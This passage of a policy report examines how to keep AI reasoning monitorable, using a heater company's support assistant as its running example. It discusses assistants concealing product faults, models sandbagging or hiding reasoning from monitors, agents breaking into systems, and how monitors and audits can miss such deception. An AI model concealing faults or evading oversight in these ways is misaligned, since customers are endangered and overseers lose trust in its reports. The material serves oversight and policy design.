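Pachocki's secondary reason is to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Kahn reports that the US government and American AI companies have accused Chinese companies of copying reasoning steps this way. Pachocki writes that monitorability has been the bigger priority, but outsiders can't easily check this, because the product would be the same with either motive.

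Customers have good reasons to want to see a model's full reasoning. *13 arguments about a transition to neuralese AIs*, a forum post written before Astra, notes that readable reasoning helps them see why a model ignored an instruction. A reply quotes a user who switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which showed its full reasoning. The user didn't think the model was smarter, but found it much easier to write prompts that made good use of its intelligence.

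Anthropic has since switched to summaries, as Duzan and Cooper Stickland found. Google showed developers Gemini's raw reasoning for a time, then replaced it with summaries in 2025. OpenAI also offers summaries. The heater company should therefore expect a summary from any of the three and ask each supplier what its summaries leave out.

#### What a customer can detect from a summary

The company keeps most of its best evidence. It can still compare the opened report with the reply, ask the assistant the same question with and without the refund target, and look for patterns across owners of the faulty batch. A summary that mentions avoiding a refund is a good reason to investigate.

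A summary that mentions nothing suspicious is very weak evidence of honesty. The model may not have written down its motive, or the summary may have left out one sentence about refunds as a minor detail. The customer also can't tell from a summary's length whether the model shortens its reasoning when someone is watching, because the length may depend mostly on the software that wrote the summary.

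The supplier can do some of this work without revealing the text. OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant compute. But a supplier's monitor is probably designed to detect sabotage and unauthorised access, and may miss a misleading answer about a thermostat. The heater company could ask the supplier to add one check to its monitor, such as whether the reasoning mentions a fault that the reply leaves out, and to share only a yes or no result. Staff would still need a way to verify those results on test conversations.

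Hiding text from customers harms oversight much less than replacing it with latent reasoning, because the supplier can still read hidden text and give investigators access after an incident. With latent reasoning, even the supplier lacks that evidence. Kahn notes that latent reasoning also makes a model harder to distil, which gives developers another commercial reason to adopt it. That reason is weak for a company that already withholds its raw reasoning.

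### Confidential matter in the transcripts

People tell a support assistant more than it needs to know. A heater customer may give an address, mention that the house will be empty next week or describe a child's burns, and the assistant may repeat all of it in its reasoning. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that monitoring each query affects users' privacy directly, unlike monitoring training runs, and that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology. Customers who expect strangers to read their messages may also leave out details that matter, such as a burning smell in a flat they aren't supposed to sublet.

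Deleting everything would protect those customers from a leak but not from a false assurance. The company has four main ways to limit the exposure, and each weakens different evidence.

| Method | How it protects customers | Signs it weakens or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Short retention: the company deletes transcripts after, say, 30 days | A leak exposes only recent conversations | Patterns that build up slowly, and all evidence about a lie that comes to light later |
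| Redaction: software removes names, addresses and health details before storage | Stored text is harder to link to a person | Lies about the removed details, and different treatment of different kinds of customer |
| Scoring without storage: the monitor reads the conversation and keeps only a score | There is no text to leak | Contradictions that a reviewer could confirm, changes in wording between conversations, and anything a better monitor might find later |
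| Restricted review: the company encrypts transcripts and lets named staff open flagged ones | Few people can read them | None from the record itself, but lies that the monitor missed stay unread |

Scoring conversations without storing them suits this company badly. When most flags are false, a reviewer has to read the conversation to find out which ones are right, and a score of 0.6 alone doesn't help a customer or a court. Storing only the flagged conversations would let reviewers check the flags, but the company couldn't measure how many lies its monitor missed unless it also kept a random sample of unflagged conversations.

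Redaction works better if the software replaces each identifying detail with a consistent label, so that "Customer A" is the same person across several conversations. The software has to use the same labels in the reasoning and the reply. It must also keep batch numbers, because a program that searches for telephone or account numbers could easily mistake a batch number for one of these and delete the only evidence of a lie.

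The main check needs very little private information. For each safety conversation, the heater company can keep the batch number, the revision of the report that the assistant opened, and a redacted copy of the reply for as long as the heaters are in use. It can keep the full transcript encrypted for a year and require two people to open it. For questions about delivery dates, where a lie does little damage, it is enough to keep scores and a small sample of conversations.

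### Who pays for readable reasoning

A developer that keeps its model's reasoning readable pays the whole cost, while its competitors and the public share the benefit. Suppose that doing this costs each of three developers $10 million a year in lost sales, and that each developer's effort saves all three $6 million apiece by preventing incidents. A developer that acts alone loses a net $4 million. If all three act, each gains $8 million. But a developer that drops out while the other two continue gains $12 million, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others.

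This is why several people inside and outside OpenAI want a shared limit. In statements quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Korbak, now at OpenAI, hopes that leading developers will commit never to train a frontier model that nobody can monitor. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thinks agreeing on bounds is in everyone's interest. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Pachocki that the industry needed careful technical specifications as well as political will. In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) insist that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI.

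Supporters of a limit disagree about how strict it should be. Hashim describes a view that no company should weaken monitorability at all to improve performance, because even a small step breaks the norm. The forum essay rejects this as a general rule, since every model does some reasoning that nobody can read and a large enough benefit could justify a little more. The Frontier Model Forum recommends architectures that need written reasoning "all else equal", but adds that other considerations may override this. OpenAI has said that it won't accept further losses of monitoring beyond a limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it hasn't said what the limit is.

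Joshua Achiam, another OpenAI employee, objects to building a shared rule around the chain of thought because he considers it too fragile to support long-term safety and expects any strategy that depends on it to fail. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that even if a useful tool will eventually fail, that is no reason to break it before a replacement exists. Both could be right. A rule could require developers to show that overseers can detect particular kinds of misconduct, by whatever method. This would meet much of Achiam's objection and still protect the chain of thought for as long as no other method works as well.

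Others expect the market to solve part of the problem. Carroll thinks monitorability will soon become a bottleneck for responsible developers, because the same amount of remaining misalignment does more harm in a more capable model. The forum essay extends this to irresponsible developers, arguing that nobody, including the developer, will want to use an unreliable system. It also warns that this may happen too late to prevent serious harm.

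The market argument works best for failures that buyers can see. A company will stop using an agent that deletes its files, but it has no reason to drop one that quietly misleads its customers. Less monitorable models make this deception harder to notice. The victims also may not be buyers. Hugging Face suffered the July break-in because of tests OpenAI was running on its own models. A shared limit therefore seems necessary for the most capable systems, even if competition is enough to keep ordinary products reasonably reliable.

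### Choosing for a particular system

The right balance depends on how much harm an undetected lie could do, whether anyone could reverse that harm, and whether evidence outside the reasoning would reveal the lie. The table applies these questions to the heater assistant, to an assistant that drafts medication orders in a hospital, and to agents that do research inside an AI company. The hospital's hardest conflict is between transparency and privacy. The AI company owns the raw reasoning and handles few patients' or customers' secrets, so it is mainly tempted to give up transparency for speed.

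| Decision | Heater assistant | Hospital medication assistant | Research agents at an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst undetected lie | A customer switches on a faulty heater | A doctor approves a dangerous dose | Agents sabotage the next model or attack another company |
| Is a less readable model acceptable? | Yes, if the comparison of file and reply passes its tests without the reasoning | Only if checks against the patient's chart catch dangerous omissions; otherwise pay the monitorability tax | No, unless another method has caught the same kinds of misconduct in tests |
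| Who reads the raw reasoning? | The supplier's monitor; the company sees summaries | The supplier's monitor, and named hospital staff for flagged orders | The company's own monitors read all of it, and outside investigators can read it after an incident |
| What to store | A minimal record of safety answers for the heaters' lifetime, and encrypted transcripts for a year | Full encrypted records for as long as the hospital keeps the patient's chart, with restricted review | Everything, including saved copies of the model |
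| How much delay to accept | Minutes, for safety answers that the monitor flags | Until a clinician has checked the order, with a manual route for emergencies | As long as a review takes, for any action that nobody can reverse |
| If monitoring stops working | Staff answer safety questions | Clinicians write the orders themselves | The company stops the agents |

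## Writing the requirement down and letting outsiders check it

The heater company's contract with its supplier needs a requirement that someone can test, and both sides need to agree in advance which results count as failure. A clause saying only that "the assistant must be transparent about product faults" would not protect anyone. If the assistant falsely denied a fault, the supplier could produce pages of readable reasoning and argue that the assistant had been transparent.

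### A requirement in six parts

Such a requirement specifies a sign of deception, the part of the system that carries the evidence, a measure, a threshold, the events that trigger a retest, and the response to a failure. Leaving one out usually creates a loophole. If the threshold covers only recall, a monitor can pass by flagging every conversation. If nothing triggers a retest, the result may describe a model the supplier has since replaced. If no response is specified, nobody has to act on a bad result. The heater company's requirement might read as follows.

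| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sign | A reply leaves the customer unaware of a fault that appears in a file the assistant opened, or the assistant answers a safety question without opening the quality report |
| Where the evidence sits | A log that the file server and the messaging service write and the assistant cannot change. It holds the batch number, the revision of the report and the reply |
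| Measure | The share of safety replies with a complete log entry, and the monitor's recall and false positive rate when it reads only the file and the reply |
| Threshold | At most 6 of a month's 6,000 safety replies lack an entry. The monitor misses at most 5 of 103 concealed faults in each of four groups of test cases, and flags at most 5 of 1,049 honest replies |
| Retest | Any change to the assistant, the monitor, the instructions or the connected files; a concealed fault that the monitor missed in real use; or six months since the last test |
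| Response to failure | Staff take over all safety questions within an hour. They check every safety reply since the last passed test and telephone any owner whom the assistant misled. The head of product safety, who has no refund target, decides when the assistant returns |

The wording avoids "lie" and "intent", which staff cannot reliably check. It also leaves out the chain of thought, so the assistant could stop writing out its reasoning and still meet the requirement. A developer that relies on reasoning to watch its research agents would need to add a requirement, for instance that the monitor's recall from reasoning alone may not fall by more than ten percentage points from one version to the next.

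It is hard for a buyer to set retest triggers because it may not know that anything has changed. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, EU rules require OpenAI to make updates when a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk. A trigger based on capability would miss an update that makes the model write less without changing its test scores. The heater company should therefore ask its supplier for notice of any change to the model or how it runs, including the number of loops and the default reasoning effort.

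### What existing rules demand

The European Union's AI Act covers records most extensively. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and other articles require the companies that supply or use them to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, interpret its output correctly and stop it. A developer could probably meet the logging duty by recording inputs, outputs and times without any of the system's reasoning. The six-month minimum is also short for a heater that may stay in use for fifteen years.

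These duties apply to listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to AI in certain regulated products. A support assistant for heaters probably falls outside them, although since August 2026 the company has had to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. The original Act applied the high-risk duties from August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties, to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses and August 2028 for products, so a company should confirm the current date for its own category.

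General-purpose models, such as the one underneath the heater assistant, come under separate rules. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 elementary calculations. Developers of such models can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and are expected to report information that bears on whether their safeguards still work. The code gives the example of a chain of thought that has become harder for people to read. Constantin points out that Korbak and colleagues requested this kind of reporting in 2025, and that the code makes it a filing with a regulator. But the code doesn't specify how readable the reasoning has to be, and the public may see only a summary of the filing.

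California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. According to TensorFeed, the law's heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, including cases where a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. A false answer about a thermostat is far too minor to qualify, and developers can report only deception they have noticed.

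OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets both the Californian and the European rules. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight, some models it uses internally. Covering internal models matters because the Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test.

IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary engineering standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, is closer to a testable requirement. It sets levels from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators, so a system can score high for one group and low for another. For users, providing a manual is enough for level 1, level 3 requires the system to explain its most recent action on request, and level 4 requires it to explain what it would do in a given situation. The designers decide which level to aim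 for. A language model can easily produce an explanation on request, but UK AISI's cheating tests showed that such an explanation may be worth little. The heater company should therefore care more about the levels for investigators, which concern what the system records.

None of these rules limits hidden reasoning. They don't cap opaque serial depth, forbid models from exchanging activations, or set a minimum for what a monitor must be able to detect. Ansari finds that the European, American and British regimes based on training compute also attach no obligations to the computation a model does in use. A developer could therefore run a trained looped model with more loops, so that it does more hidden reasoning, without crossing any training-compute threshold.

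### What developers could disclose

At a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Jacob Davies and Oliver Guest proposed standard disclosures to fill part of this gap. In their paper, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, they ask developers to give qualified outsiders access to raw reasoning and to publish four indicators. Davies and Bearman updated the paper in November 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, and audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October.

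| Indicator | What the developer would report | Audit result for the three developers |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the reasoning, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), as rated by a model that researchers have calibrated against human ratings | Partial for all |
| Faithfulness | Scores on a set of tests of whether the reasoning reflects the model's computation, before and after the later stages of training | Partial for all |
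| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitoring system, and any important difference between the tested system and the one in use | Partial for all |
| Uplift | How well a monitor does with actions only, reasoning only, and everything | Full for all |

Faithfulness needs several tests because reasoning can mislead in different ways. Planted hints can reveal a model that decides first and justifies its answer afterwards. Testers can alter part of the reasoning to find out whether the model uses its content. If they change "batch 417" to "batch 900" in the heater assistant's reasoning and the assistant still gives the answer for batch 417, the text probably wasn't guiding the answer. Testers can also reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording probably carried information that an ordinary reader wouldn't see.

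The November version still requires access to the model's raw reasoning and now also requires details of its architecture. A looped model may still produce a chain of thought while depending on it less, so access to the text alone could falsely reassure outsiders. All three developers received a "partial" for access and architecture.

The paper concludes, somewhat generously, that the full set is feasible, because at least one developer has reported each indicator. Uplift is the only indicator that any of the three developers reports in full, and they use different tasks, conditions and measures for it, so nobody can rank them. "Partial" can mean that a developer tested only one subject area, or published the result in a research paper instead of its release documents.

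Davies and Guest chose the indicators from 21 candidates. They scored each from 1 to 5 on how informative it is, whether a method exists, whether outsiders could verify it, how easily developers could collect it, and how likely developers would be to adopt it. Naturalness tied with the length of the reasoning at 18 points out of 25, and they chose naturalness because it measures readability directly. About ten researchers reviewed the top candidates and mainly advised against prescribing particular tests.

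Davies and Bearman still follow this advice, partly because a developer can train for a named test. But a developer that chooses its own test can also choose an easy one. A requirement needs a sign, a kind of measure, a threshold and a response to failure, and the indicators supply only the first two. For example, OpenAI disclosed a substantial fall in monitorability for Astra, drew heavy criticism and released the model anyway. The paper accepts this as a sign that reputational pressure may not be enough.

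### Redwood Research's plan for reporting architecture

Most of the indicators describe effects, so they can reveal a decline only once a model exists. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) also asks for information about causes. Developers would report on their architectures, share their evidence on monitorability and publish a policy. The reports would cover every general-purpose model inside the company that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes. Covering prototypes is useful because a developer can abandon one much more easily than a finished product.

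The architecture report would give opaque serial depth, preferably as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth. Developers would publish their counting method and apply it to open-weight models too. This would have settled much of the argument over Pachocki's "factor of two". Developers would also disclose whether their agents exchange activations or store shared memories as activations, since a depth figure alone may not show this.

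Outsiders wouldn't have to see the design to check these figures. Redwood Research suggests that interviews with employees might be enough, if staff also had a way to alert the outside checker when the company's account is false. This would make a deliberate lie risky, because many engineers know roughly how their model works. It would catch honest mistakes less reliably, since employees may all repeat the same wrong calculation.

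A developer could also, or instead, report how well its models do without written reasoning. Suppose that in past models each point gained on a combined index of test scores came with about one point gained on the same tests without written reasoning. If a new design gains two points overall and six without written reasoning, the extra four are evidence that it favours silent reasoning. This comparison doesn't reveal how the design works, which should appeal to a company worried about its secrets.

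Redwood wants evidence on monitorability from stress tests that give a model a harmful side task and a reason to conceal it. Testers would first simply ask the model to conceal the task and later train it to do so, because a sandbagging model might otherwise seem worse at hiding than it is. They would also examine real misbehaviour from the company's own use and look for the largest reasoning steps that the model never wrote down. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets. This would happen about every six months, and possibly whenever a new method makes an advanced model significantly deeper.

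The policy document would state which designs the company considers risky, what evidence would show that such a design is safe to monitor, and how the company weighs monitorability against performance. This comes close to a requirement that a company could be shown to fail, since outsiders could compare its next model with the evidence it had promised. However, Redwood Research would let each company set its own standard for passing. It concedes that the proposal would expose some intellectual property, but argues that the public interest outweighs the loss.

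### Who checks the developer

A developer's figures can be accurate and still mislead, because the developer picks the tests and the examples. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much depends on what a reader is allowed to see. Its section on misalignment argues from eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that their known faults would do little harm. It also lists weaknesses in the argument, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

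Three METR researchers reviewed that section in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

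The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version, which contained examples that the public version left out. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public could not have learned this from Anthropic's report alone. The examples did not overturn the verdict of low risk, but they weakened part of the case for it. This will matter more with later models, because as capabilities grow, the case for low risk can no longer rely on limited capabilities and has to depend more on monitoring.

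Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. It did neither, and they made only minor changes after its comments. METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later. It saw extensive non-public data and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. Such a disclosure reveals no secrets and lets readers judge how far to trust what remains.

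In the November review, METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. The policy changes listed in Anthropic's August report include an update to its threshold for automated research. The company may have had good reasons for the update, but when one organisation sets the threshold, runs the test and announces the result, outsiders can't tell whether a change improves the threshold or just suits the organisation.

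Preparing transcripts for an outside reviewer can reveal incidents that an internal search missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and disclosed three. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

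OpenAI has begun letting outside assessors work in a secure environment on its premises. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the pilot assessors. They work under rules that cover disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The rules on conflicts matter because some assessors may want to sell OpenAI other services. OpenAI also chose the assessors, as a company chooses its financial auditor, which is one reason to want standards for auditors that no single developer writes.

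The heater company needs much less. It can pay a testing laboratory to write the 412 concealed-fault cases and keep them secret from the engineers. The laboratory can also draw 100 replies at random from the messaging service and check whether each one is in the log. It should be free to publish its verdict and to say whether the company withheld anything important.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument with evidence for each step, whereas a single test result supports only one step. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for training advanced models, but doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as in those industries, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.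 By November, OpenAI also required a review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

For the heater company, the top claim might be that staff will correct at least 90% of the answers that conceal a recorded fault before the customer relies on them. This depends on the log covering the conversation, the monitor flagging it and a reviewer recognising the problem. If those happen 99.9%, 90% and 95% of the time, the company corrects

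0.999 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.85

or about 85% of them. Every part may have passed its own test, yet the claim fails. The company could then improve the monitor, whose 90% is the lowest figure, or make a weaker claim.

A safety case can also give false confidence if its author looks only for supporting evidence. An outsider should try to find flaws in each step, for example by asking whether reviewers still recognise 95% of the cases at the end of a long shift. Anthropic's report allowed this kind of criticism by setting out its eight claims, so METR could accept the conclusion and still reject much of the support for it.

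### Reporting, audits or fixed limits

Few people in this debate object to measuring monitorability. In his talk, Korbak said that developing measures and using them in decisions about training and deployment seemed to have no significant downsides, whereas most other policies involved complex trade-offs. People disagree about whether anyone should compel developers to measure monitorability, and about what should follow from a bad result.

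The Frontier Model Forum favours voluntary norms and recommends that developers report monitorability results once standard evaluations exist. That condition is reasonable, since results from incompatible tests can confuse more than they inform, but it also lets every developer wait. Voluntary reports can be surprisingly frank. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's August report, has sections on the company's exposure of the chain of thought to grading pressure and on an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. But a company can stop being frank at any time, and is most tempted to when its problems are most serious.

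In a statement of its policy aims, OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety regulation based on capability, and supports four California bills, including SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. Such rules would also bind its competitors, which removes part of the disadvantage of acting alone. But a rule based on capability could still fail to make deception detectable, because two equally capable models can differ greatly in how much of their reasoning people can read.

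Developers' most concrete objection is that disclosure could expose trade secrets. Raw reasoning helps competitors train copies, and a description of an architecture may be worth even more to them. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic would generally seek to share architectural information with outside evaluators where it is "highly relevant" to a risk assessment, but warns of a high risk of accidental leaks. Protecting trade secrets is a strong reason not to publish designs, but a weaker reason to stop a few people from inspecting them under supervision. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which developers shared internal models and their raw chains of thought with METR on agreed terms.

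The objection that standards would be premature is harder to answer. If a law had adopted OpenAI's original monitorability score in early 2026, it would have included the statistical error that Guan and colleagues later corrected, and regulators might have penalized a model for concealment that never happened. A legislature can reduce this risk by specifying who must report, which questions they must answer and what happens after a failure, and leaving the choice of test to a body that can revise it every few months. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for a similar approach, with agreed safeguards now and stronger rules as experience accumulates.

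Supporters of fixed limits think that even compulsory reporting would only document the decline. A ceiling on opaque serial depth would apply before training begins, and a model couldn't pass by behaving well in a test. But the measured depth depends on the counting method. Google DeepMind's figure for Gemma3-1B is more than twice Redwood's, so a limit between the two would ban the model under one method and allow it under the other. A legal limit would have to specify the method, or use a multiple of a named public model. It would also have to be low enough to matter, and the figures experts have proposed differ by a factor of hundreds.

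Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, whose essay Davies and Bearman summarise, want commitments or possibly regulation to preserve transparent architectures. They would require any developer that moves away from written reasoning to show that monitorability hasn't suffered. This avoids choosing a number of steps and leaves room for a better method than reading the chain of thought, but it relies on tests, which a capable model may recognise. A generous ceiling on depth would therefore be a useful backstop, even if it is too crude to be the main rule.

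While this argument continues, the heater company can ask its supplier to have an independent assessor state how deep the model is relative to a public model, and whether the supplier withheld anything that affected the assessor's conclusions. If the supplier refuses, the company should give no weight to clean-looking reasoning and rely on comparing the file with the reply.
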